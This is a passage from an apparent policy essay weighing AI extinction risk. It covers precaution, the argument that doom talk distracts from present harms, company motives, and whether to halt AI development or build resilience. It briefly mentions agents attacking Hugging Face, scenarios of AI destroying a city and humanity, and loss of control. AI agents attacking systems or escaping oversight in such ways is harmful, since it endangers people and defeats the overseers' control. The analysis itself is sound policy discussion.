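The size of a possible loss does not show whether a policy would make that loss more or less likely. Suppose a restriction has an even chance of lowering the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point and an even chance of raising it by as much, perhaps by driving research into secret laboratories. The expected effect on survival is zero, however many lives are at stake. Price's principle is therefore a strong argument for investigating the danger but a weak one for any particular law. Narayanan and Kapoor demand strong evidence before a government limits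 people's freedom, which is compatible with requiring much less evidence to justify an investigation. Price mentions that criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution because wrongful convictions do so much harm.

His aviation standard also needs a unit. Airlines' safety record is measured per flight, and passengers accept it because they can count the flights. It is unclear what the equivalent unit would be for AI.

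### Precaution and the choice of scope

Some governments prefer the precautionary principle to expected value when a technology might do grave harm. Vredenburgh's version is roughly that a government should not choose a policy with "a suitable likelihood of a very serious harm," even if it would also bring great benefits. Because the principle doesn't specify how many decisions to judge at once, Vredenburgh thinks it may not favor a ban on dangerous AI, although it seems to.

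Suppose a regulator forbids anything with more than a one in 1,000 chance of causing extinction. It could then approve a model with a risk of one in 100,000. If it approves a thousand such models with independent risks, the total risk is about 1 percent, ten times the limit, but no single approval breaks the rule. Although these releases look reckless when judged together, Vredenburgh argues that precaution may favor each one when judged alone, because each adds a tiny risk and brings real benefits, such as medical uses.

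Kasirzadeh's accumulative risks are the clearest example of this form, but the risk of takeover also has it if each slightly stronger model adds a little to that risk. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will choose to look at the whole set, given the slow response to climate change. In principle, a government could cap the total risk for a decade and count every developer's risk against the cap, as countries do with carbon budgets. But someone would have to distinguish a risk of one in 100,000 from one in 10,000, and no existing method can do that for AI.

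For accumulative risk, Vredenburgh suggests a method that doesn't require a probability of extinction. After the financial crisis, central banks began to run stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Regulators don't need to know when the shock will come. They could similarly test whether hospitals and power companies could keep working if an AI model they all relied on failed for all of them on the same day.

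### Deciding without an agreed number

A policymaker can ask how high the risk would have to be for a measure to be worth its cost. Suppose a research program costs $10 billion and would remove one hundredth of whatever risk of extinction exists. At the US government's value of about $10 million per life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. The program is then worth its cost if the risk is above about 0.03 percent. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent and the experts' estimate of 3 percent are both well above that, so the two groups can agree to fund the program while disagreeing about the risk.

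Suppose a ban costs $10 trillion and would halve the risk. It is worth its cost only if the risk is above about 0.6 percent, which lies between the two medians, so the disagreement matters, and averaging the estimates would not resolve it. The costs and effects in both examples are invented, and people would dispute the real ones too. But the examples show how to distinguish measures that depend on an exact estimate from those that do not. If the risk is one in a million, neither measure is worth its cost for reducing that risk alone, and the program would need other benefits, such as better computer security, to justify it.

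Governments should also consider the range of estimates. *Evaluating and selecting arguments in the context of higher order uncertainty* supports representing disagreement among experts with sets of probabilities, because a simple average can seem more precise than the evidence justifies. For example, averaging 3 percent and 0.38 percent gives 1.69 percent, which represents neither group's view.

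In biology, reviewers who judge whether research could help someone make a weapon also reach very different conclusions. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* recommends better group discussion, common standards for how much risk to tolerate, and cheaper safety measures. The last recommendation applies well to AI, because people need less agreement about the danger to adopt a cheap precaution.

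Policymakers could know the exact probability of doom and still not know which measure to choose. Cappelen and colleagues note that the chance of doom given a particular safety strategy may matter more, and their survival stories show how strategies can conflict. In one of their scenarios, a safety device stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further development, and a stronger AI that can defeat the device destroys humanity in 2040. They conclude that people who hope for a ban should prepare to use accidents to win support for one. Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who left safety rules loose in the hope of an accident would be using the victims as a mere means. The regulator would also need an accident bad enough to bring about a ban but not bad enough to end humanity. The moral objection does not apply to preparing a response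 to accidents that happen anyway.

Such preparation can begin before people agree on the size of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought a global catastrophe by 2100 would be about five times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. People who disagree about the absolute figures could still agree to monitor how fast AI is progressing. A legislature could decide now that specific evidence, such as a major AI-enabled attack on a power grid, will trigger stricter testing. Hickman's skeptic, who gives that attack a 1 percent chance, would think the rule very unlikely to take effect and would have little reason to oppose it.

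## Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms, and whom it serves

Many critics think that talk of extinction draws attention away from other harms, because politicians and journalists who are discussing a hypothetical superintelligence are not discussing biased software, fraud or surveillance. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Distraction Argument. Critics who make it often also accuse AI companies of encouraging talk of extinction because it benefits them.

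### From *Nature* to *Wired*

The journal *Nature* made the argument prominent in June 2023, in the editorial that later provoked Huw Price. Its editors complained that talk of doomsday drives countries to compete over AI, which attracts investment and weakens calls for regulation. They also thought it let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. That month Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the warnings a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. Thorstad argued in 2024 that political leaders use the subject to distract from their own failure to deal with existing problems.

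The argument returned in autumn 2026, when Gebru told *Wired* that the talk of doom was "meant to distract us." In a passage that Moskovitz (2026) quoted on Mastodon, she asked, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" She said that when a bridge falls, people ask who built it so badly, not whether the bridge was ethical. Her analogy is right about responsibility, since a company that releases a dangerous system should answer for it whether or not the system had goals. But the analogy doesn't make the danger smaller. Engineers who investigate a collapse also study what happened inside the structure, because they need to know whether other bridges will fall. METR did the same kind of study on the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

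In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball complains that journalists hardly asked where Jacob Coxon's and Evan Hubinger's claims came from, and assumed that the people who build a technology must know best. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable," the presenter answered only, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks the AI industry has set the terms of debate for years by presenting its leaders as geniuses whose creations most people can't understand.

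Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the Distraction Argument roughly like this:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, it lets AI companies steer public discussion toward future risks, and it leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts people from the harms AI causes today.
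3. Therefore it distracts people from those harms.

"Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk: A Philosophical Analysis" assesses the argument that talk of extinction distracts from other harms. It examines whether each alleged effect is real, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone, and finds the argument largely unsupported. Risto Uuk, a co-author, has a stake in the answer because he works for the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

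The argument combines claims that need different kinds of evidence. Experiments and polls can show whether the public stops caring about ordinary harms when it hears about extinction. Checking whether governments and foundations neglect those harms requires looking at budgets and laws. Companies could gain from the alarm even if it distracted nobody, so whether they do is a separate question.

### What frightening headlines do to readers

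In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction draws public attention away from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

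Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

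Participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The three main measures were how capable AI is of causing an outcome, how likely the outcome is within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings:

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | P value | Corrected P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
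| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.01 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
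| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would fall below 0.05 by luck even if no headline changed anyone's mind, so Hoes and Gilardi also corrected the P values for the number of tests.

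The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, without making them think it was less capable of causing immediate harms. In the first study, the rating for immediate harms also rose, perhaps because one kind of bad news about AI made other kinds more believable.

Only one result supports the Distraction Argument. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, a drop of 0.42. After correction, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not recur in Study 3, even though that study was larger and had each participant rate every statement rather than one of each kind. The drop was therefore probably due to chance. But half of the people in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so Study 3 would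 have missed an effect confined to Britain.

In Study 3, every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. Surprisingly, participants rated the impact of both kinds about the same. They are unlikely to think biased software is as bad as a catastrophe for humanity, so the impact question may have measured something vaguer, such as how seriously people take a subject.

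The experiments are good evidence against the simple argument that people who start to worry about extinction stop worrying about everything else. They are weaker evidence against the version most critics hold. Participants read five headlines once and answered immediately, whereas the public hears such warnings for months. Participants could also rate every risk highly, but a legislature with a month left in its session cannot pass every bill. Because Hoes and Gilardi chose what people read, they could not observe whether editors who run more stories about superintelligence run fewer about surveillance.

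### Public worries after Coxon's resignation

Americans saw far more than five headlines in the weeks after Coxon resigned on September 8, 2026. If the public had only a fixed amount of concern, worry about ordinary harms should have shrunk as worry about extinction grew.

Worry about extinction has grown among American liberals but not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 percent of liberals are now concerned that AI will end humanity, up from 42 percent in 2023. Among conservatives, the share barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026) found that 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

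Yet when Quinnipiac asked the same people which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten want the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes a public that worries about jobs and wants to slow AI down without stopping it. Six weeks after the resignation, researchers at Chapman University published their annual survey of what Americans fear. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), people were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change or running short of money.

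On this evidence, the public still seems worried about jobs, and that worry was rising before Coxon's posts. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27 percent of workers thought technology could make their job obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. Gallup published that figure a week after the posts, so it can't be used to measure their effect.

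The polls are limited as evidence because the pollsters asked different questions and respondents can say they worry about many risks without having to choose among them. Concern about AI may also rise and fall as a whole, so two worries could grow together even if one slightly holds back the other. YouGov found something like this in an earlier poll. More Americans feared extinction than in March 2025, and slightly more were very concerned about particular harms, but fewer expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry. General unease has hardly changed for three years. In surveys by Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, and it was 52 percent again in June 2026.

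### Money and political time

Foundations and governments have to choose what to pay for, so the Distraction Argument is more plausible for them than for the public. AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates the effects of automated decisions, thinks they have chosen badly. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp argue that people who put the distant future first receive far more than their share of resources. They mainly cite the $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, had directed to AI safety research by 2023. They also describe how Open Philanthropy's fellowship program placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, shortly before he became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

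The sum is much larger than the budgets of groups that study immediate harms. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million for two years, about one three-hundredth as much. But a gap in funding doesn't show that one group took money from the other. If extinction warnings had drawn funding away from work on immediate harms, the usual funders of that work should have given less after spring 2023, when the warnings became front-page news.

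Funders of work on AI's present harms gave more. The Ford Foundation's support for Gebru's institute rose from about $330,000 a year, under an earlier three-year grant of $1 million, to $550,000 a year. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, went from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three, nearly four times as much per year. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects, but did not say how quickly they would spend it. Swoboda and colleagues report that interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, also held steady or grew that year.

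This record is dated, and it was never conclusive. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so they may have made some of these decisions before the warnings. Interest in AI was also growing quickly after the release of ChatGPT, which could have raised spending on immediate harms even if talk of extinction held it back a little. The figures rule out a sudden collapse in support, but not a modest loss over several years.

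Policies from that period also suggest that talk of extinction did not crowd out other harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. The critics' best example is the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk concerned extreme dangers. Its organizers replied that dangers that cross borders need international talks, and that other bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation. Governments had largely moved on from existential risk by the Paris summit of early 2025.

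Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) welcomes that change. It accepts that a superintelligence with badly specified goals could be extremely dangerous, and that developers must eventually solve the problem. But it recommends spending most time and money on more urgent harms, because it considers superintelligence a remote prospect. It is reasonable to put more resources into present harms than into a distant one that might not happen.

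The trouble is that the recommendation depends on a date. In July 2025, Brookings could find "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research even at the level of an ordinary human technician. Sixteen months later, METR estimated that AI was causing most of a doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic. By Brookings' own reasoning, the case for putting the subject off is now much weaker. (Brookings discloses that Meta, which has an interest in how governments regulate AI, is one of its donors.)

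Müller and Spielkamp accept that work on present harms and work on future harms could help each other. But they think this becomes impossible when longtermists multiply even a small chance of extinction by a nearly endless number of future people, because no violation of anyone's rights today can matter as much as the result. They think the two approaches will stay in conflict until longtermists give up that calculation.

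That is a fair criticism of some longtermist reasoning, but most warnings about extinction don't depend on the calculation. Hubinger's estimate concerns the next ten years, and a 10 percent chance that everyone now alive will die is alarming even without counting future people. Müller and Spielkamp also weaken their case when they suggest that human rights violations could erode democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against existential threats. If so, longtermists have a strong reason to care about those violations, much as Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk implies.

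Whether attention to extinction is a distraction depends on how large the risk is. A legislature would waste any time it spent on a one-in-a-billion risk, but if the risk is one in ten, a legislature would be distracted if it spent all its time on deepfakes. People who call the subject a distraction have usually already decided that the risk is small, and data on grants or headlines won't persuade anyone who disagrees with them about that.

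### What companies gain from the alarm

Accusations about the motives behind extinction warnings have become harsher since 2023. Duran (2026) introduces an interview with Gebru, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, by asking whether the "apocalyptic storyline" is a huge marketing scheme for seizing natural resources and consolidating power. Marcus, who doubts the extinction scenario on other grounds, also thinks alarm has made AI companies richer.

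Talk of extinction could help AI companies raise money, because a company that says its product might overpower humanity is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which is what investors hope to hear. Investment did grow as the warnings spread. Swoboda and colleagues cite an estimate that investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they think ChatGPT explains this better, because its success excited investors and frightened other people at the same time. Showing that fear itself attracts money would require comparing periods that differed in alarm but not in technical progress, which is difficult because the two tend to rise together.

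By 2026 investors also had a more ordinary reason to put money into AI, since OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in revenue at a rate of more than $100 billion a year. Warnings may still help slightly to attract investment, but a government that believes them might restrict the product. People on the left who distrust AI companies can also take the warnings literally and turn them against the companies, as the headline of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* shows.

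There is better evidence that alarm gives executives access to power. Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, reports that President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed voluntary safety standards at the White House on September 29. Six days earlier, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face had briefed the UN Security Council on AI's risks. At the signing, Trump said, "We have a very big lead, and we're going to keep our lead." *Nature* had predicted much of this in 2023, including the race between countries.

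Gebru's explanation is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accuses the companies of promoting "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid liability under existing laws. She thinks they would rather discuss superintelligence than their "faulty, unreliable systems." The timing supports her, because the most prominent result of three weeks of public alarm was a nonbinding agreement. It is less clear that the alarm caused the agreement, or that the companies would have faced tougher rules without it. The president listens to executives in most large industries, and Trump's remarks suggest he was thinking mainly about competition.

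Swoboda and colleagues object that companies threatened with regulation normally play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco and energy companies did. But the comparison doesn't refute Gebru, because an AI company can exaggerate what its future products might do while playing down the faults of its current ones. A better test is whether companies keep quiet about present faults, and they don't always. In February 2024, for example, Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate images from its Gemini model "unacceptable," and the company took the feature offline.

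If the aim is to win public trust, alarm has failed badly. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Eighty-six percent wanted to require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI down, which is close to the opposite of self-regulation.

### Rules that protect large firms

Some critics suspect that large AI companies want strict rules because the cost would fall hardest on smaller competitors. If every developer had to pay $10 million a year for safety audits, a company with annual revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.02 percent of it on them, while one with $100 million would spend 10 percent. The large company might accept that cost in exchange for having fewer rivals.

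This charge differs from Gebru's and is hard to combine with it. Voluntary standards do not constrain a rival that ignores them, so a company that wanted to crush its rivals would ask for binding law. Different companies might want different things, and one company might change its mind as it grows. But critics should say which charge they mean, because the remedies conflict. Binding rules would answer Gebru's complaint, but they might also give the large companies what the other critics say they want.

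Legislators can also write rules that spare small developers. The bill that Newsom vetoed applied only to the largest models, and one of his objections was that it ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed the bill. Their opposition counts against the claim that these companies use fear of catastrophe to obtain rules against their rivals. It fits better with Gebru's view that they will resist any rule they cannot control.

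### People who paid to speak

Many of the people who warn about extinction don't profit from doing so. Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. If they were right, OpenAI was trying to suppress some warnings about its technology, which is some evidence against the claim that it benefits from them.

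Ball could answer that these people are sincere but mistaken. He suspects that the industry's leaders have come to believe their own myth, and employees who spend years among colleagues with the same fear may absorb it too. This is possible, and it would explain why people give up money for the cause. But the accusation would then no longer be that the industry invented a danger to sell a product.

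The accusation of self-interest also applies to some who make the Distraction Argument. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, made that argument in November 2023 when he warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out AI's immediate challenges. Meta had good commercial reasons to make it, since fear of catastrophe could lead to limits on the powerful models it was giving away. If a motive were enough to discredit a claim, Clegg's interest would count against the Distraction Argument as much as Sam Altman's does against the extinction argument.

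A motive for making a claim does not show that the claim is false. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. A motive does reduce how much weight a listener should give to the speaker's word. This matters for AI because some of the most important evidence is still testimony from insiders. Hubinger has published no calculation behind his estimate, and Anthropic redacted much of what METR saw. Ball is right that journalists should have asked about such things. The natural remedy is to give outsiders access to the evidence, which would help them judge whether a danger is real or exaggerated.

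### Whether to avoid the word

Some people who fear extinction avoid mentioning it and talk instead about job losses or terrorists with chatbots, hoping officials will find these easier to believe. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, written with Yudkowsky, Soares calls this approach "too clever by half" and expects it to backfire.

His first reason is that the tactic is dishonest and listeners notice. People who argue about a problem they consider secondary tend to argue badly, and then look confused or evasive. He also thinks the tactic is unnecessary. He recalls dinners at which a guest cautiously raised the danger of AI-assisted terrorism, and an elected official replied that he was more afraid of self-improving AI that could wipe everyone out and might be only three years away.

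The point about honesty is convincing, and it also applies to Gebru's complaint, since the public would have more reason to suspect a hidden agenda if people concealed their real fear. The dinners are weaker evidence, because officials who agree to dine with Soares are probably more interested in superintelligence than their colleagues, and a frank conversation is much easier to get than a vote. The response of Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the US Defense Department's center for AI, is more telling. He praised the book by Yudkowsky and Soares and called for precautions against the worst outcomes, while saying that he doubted AI would lead to extinction. Plain talk about extinction can evidently move someone to support precautions without convincing them that extinction is likely.

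Soares adds that there may be no time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to superintelligence. His last reason is that measures against deepfakes or terrorists would not stop anyone from building one. He has watched acquaintances promote such measures for years, and thinks their efforts have achieved nothing that would prevent it.

This last reason partly supports the critics Soares disagrees with. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that distraction is a serious problem, partly because rules against present harms may also reduce existential risk. But they concede that some measures help with only one of the two. For example, removing racist material from training data might make a model fairer without helping to prevent a takeover. If Soares is right that the remedies overlap very little, a legislature with time for only one major AI law has to choose between them, and attention to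 extinction does take attention away from present harms.

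## Restricting AI or making society resilient

Whether one policy can address both extinction and other harms depends on which part of the risk it reduces. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, applies a formula from risk analysis to the debate:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The hazard is the probability that something dangerous happens. Exposure is the value of what people could lose, and vulnerability is roughly the share of it that the event would destroy. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that someone releases an engineered virus, all 8 billion people are exposed, and the virus would kill one in a hundred of them. The expected loss is 0.1 × 8 billion × 0.01, or 8 million lives. Halving the chance of a release would save as many lives on average as halving the share of people who would die.

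Nonproliferation policy lowers the hazard by limiting who may build or hold the most capable AI, or by banning it altogether. Resilience policy lowers vulnerability by strengthening society's ability to resist, absorb and recover from harm from any source.

What people fear from AI largely determines whether they want to reduce the hazard or society's vulnerability to it. Someone who expects a rogue superintelligence to kill everyone thinks society would have no defense, so they can only try to reduce the hazard. Someone who fears the accumulative collapse Kasirzadeh describes sees many small hazards that nobody could ban one by one, and would rather strengthen hospitals and power grids. Someone who fears terrorists can support both approaches, because a government can keep a dangerous model away from them and also stockpile vaccines. People who fear tyranny have a reason to distrust restrictions,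 since someone powerful has to enforce them. Gradual disempowerment fits the distinction between hazard and vulnerability worst, because a society could withstand every shock and still hand over control.

Benthall thinks the alarm about AI often misidentifies the hazard. If an engineered virus kills people, the direct hazard is the virus. If such a virus is possible, people might eventually design it without AI, and AI would only let them do it sooner. He therefore wants strong public health institutions, and liability rules that cover anyone who makes such a virus. This is a good argument for those measures but a weaker one against restricting AI. If the virus comes sooner, there is less time to prepare, and AI could also give far more people the skill to make one, as in Nielsen's example of a doomsday cult.

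### The case for a halt

Barnett and Scher make the most detailed case for restriction. They distinguish an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let governments stop dangerous AI development whenever they chose, from a "Halt", the decision to use it. A Halt would last until researchers had good reason to believe they could continue safely, which might take decades.

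A person can support giving governments the ability to monitor the largest AI projects without supporting a halt. That ability would also help governments deal with terrorism or a sudden military imbalance, even if they never ordered a halt. The main tool would be control over specialized chips. Training a leading model takes many thousands of them, so a large project is hard to hide.

Barnett and Scher compare this plan with three alternatives. In a US national project, the American government races to build advanced AI and gain control over its development worldwide. "Light touch" resembles the present, with private companies and few rules. Under a threat of sabotage, countries hold each other back by threatening to disrupt rival projects. They rate the risks like this:

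| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments, and MIRI, where they work, already favored a halt. But the table usefully separates two kinds of nonproliferation. A national project limits who may build advanced AI, which keeps it from terrorists but leaves one government racing toward a technology it may not be able to control. A halt stops everyone, though it still gets only a medium rating for lock-in, where the world gets stuck with harmful values or rulers. Barnett and Scher also admit that a halt would be difficult to implement, would delay AI's benefits and is not a complete strategy.

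The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025, makes a similar but much shorter proposal. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. Unlike the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, it proposes a policy. Its preamble lists lost freedoms, economic obsolescence and threats to national security alongside extinction, so a person could sign it without believing that AI would kill anyone. The statement does not explain who would decide when scientists agreed or how countries would enforce the ban.

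### The delays and limits of November 2026

AI companies have begun to accept a milder form of restriction. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when AI above a given level of capability is developed in a country or worldwide. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) adopted the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

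His second essay, on November 30, explained the six-week delay to pretraining Anthropic's next model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage. Anthropic wanted time to align the model better and to protect its weights, the numbers needed to copy it. Amodei called the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He also committed Anthropic to an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using each new frontier model to research better ones, and proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for this wait.

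Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much time these steps would buy, using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence. Their estimates supply the two rows about superintelligence in this table, and Lifland's supply the rest:

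| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
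| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The pretraining delay gains little time because the company's other research continues. A waiting period gains more because it applies to each new model, so the delays add up. But researchers can keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

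In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. A 60-day wait is estimated to delay superintelligence by 2.1 days per day of waiting, and at that rate a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days. The real figure would probably be higher, because the rate falls as the wait gets longer (it is 2.6 for a 14-day wait). Both sets of estimates come from the same group's modeling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and Lifland describes his figures as highly uncertain.

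Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to someone driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He had earlier described Amodei's September proposal as slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50, and thought the driver should stop. After seeing the 14-day figure, he raised the slower speed to 85. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

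These criticisms are fair if the aim is to postpone superintelligence. But six weeks of security work could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later than they otherwise would, because a thief who copied the model weights could undo every other precaution. The bigger disagreement is about what slowing down should lead to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian countries might build it first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an immediate pause on AI research, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the US resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind.

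OpenAI made its own proposal the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*, where Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As Constantin (2026) summarizes the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, companies would agree on a series of thresholds and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

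OpenAI wants to measure capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that gives each correct next word a one in eight chance has a perplexity of 8. The score is easy to compute, but it doesn't directly measure whether a model can break into a computer or deceive a supervisor. Constantin also notes that the proposal sets no initial limit, names nobody to check compliance and includes no penalty.

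In July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Altman had given a different reason for slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he said companies might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against its new abilities. On this view, restricting AI is a way to make society more resilient, and how useful a delay is depends on the work people do during it.

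### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think making society resilient should come first. Their essay *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, replies to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson had accepted their view that AI would change the economy slowly but thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary rules.

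Narayanan and Kapoor judge how extraordinary a rule is by three features: whether it addresses harms that people expect but have not yet seen, whether it restricts people other than those who do the harm, and whether it bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency order. The more of these features a rule has, the stronger its justification must be. The halt MIRI proposes has the first two but need not have the third, because legislatures could approve a treaty in the ordinary way.

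Their main practical objection is that restriction will not last. Keeping nuclear weapons from spreading has taken inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it has been feasible only because bombs require enriched uranium, which is very hard to make. They see no comparable physical constraint on AI. The basic techniques are widely known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best.

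Barnett and Scher would answer that chips are a bottleneck. They are now, but how useful they are for controlling AI depends on how many a dangerous project needs. Suppose a project requires 100,000 chips today, and better methods reduce that number by two thirds each year. After four years, it would need about 1,200. A government that watched only the largest data centers would miss it, so governments would have to keep lowering the threshold for inspection or also restrict research into better methods. Barnett and Scher recognize this difficulty, since their agenda covers the protection of research secrets and the question of what could control AI besides chips and security.

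Narayanan and Kapoor fear that each failure would lead to tighter control, from licenses for models to limits on what researchers may publish or where they may work. They recall that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The precedent shows that a government can overestimate a danger and block something valuable, but it is less useful for judging AI because nobody seriously argued that encryption might kill everyone.

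#### What resilience consists of

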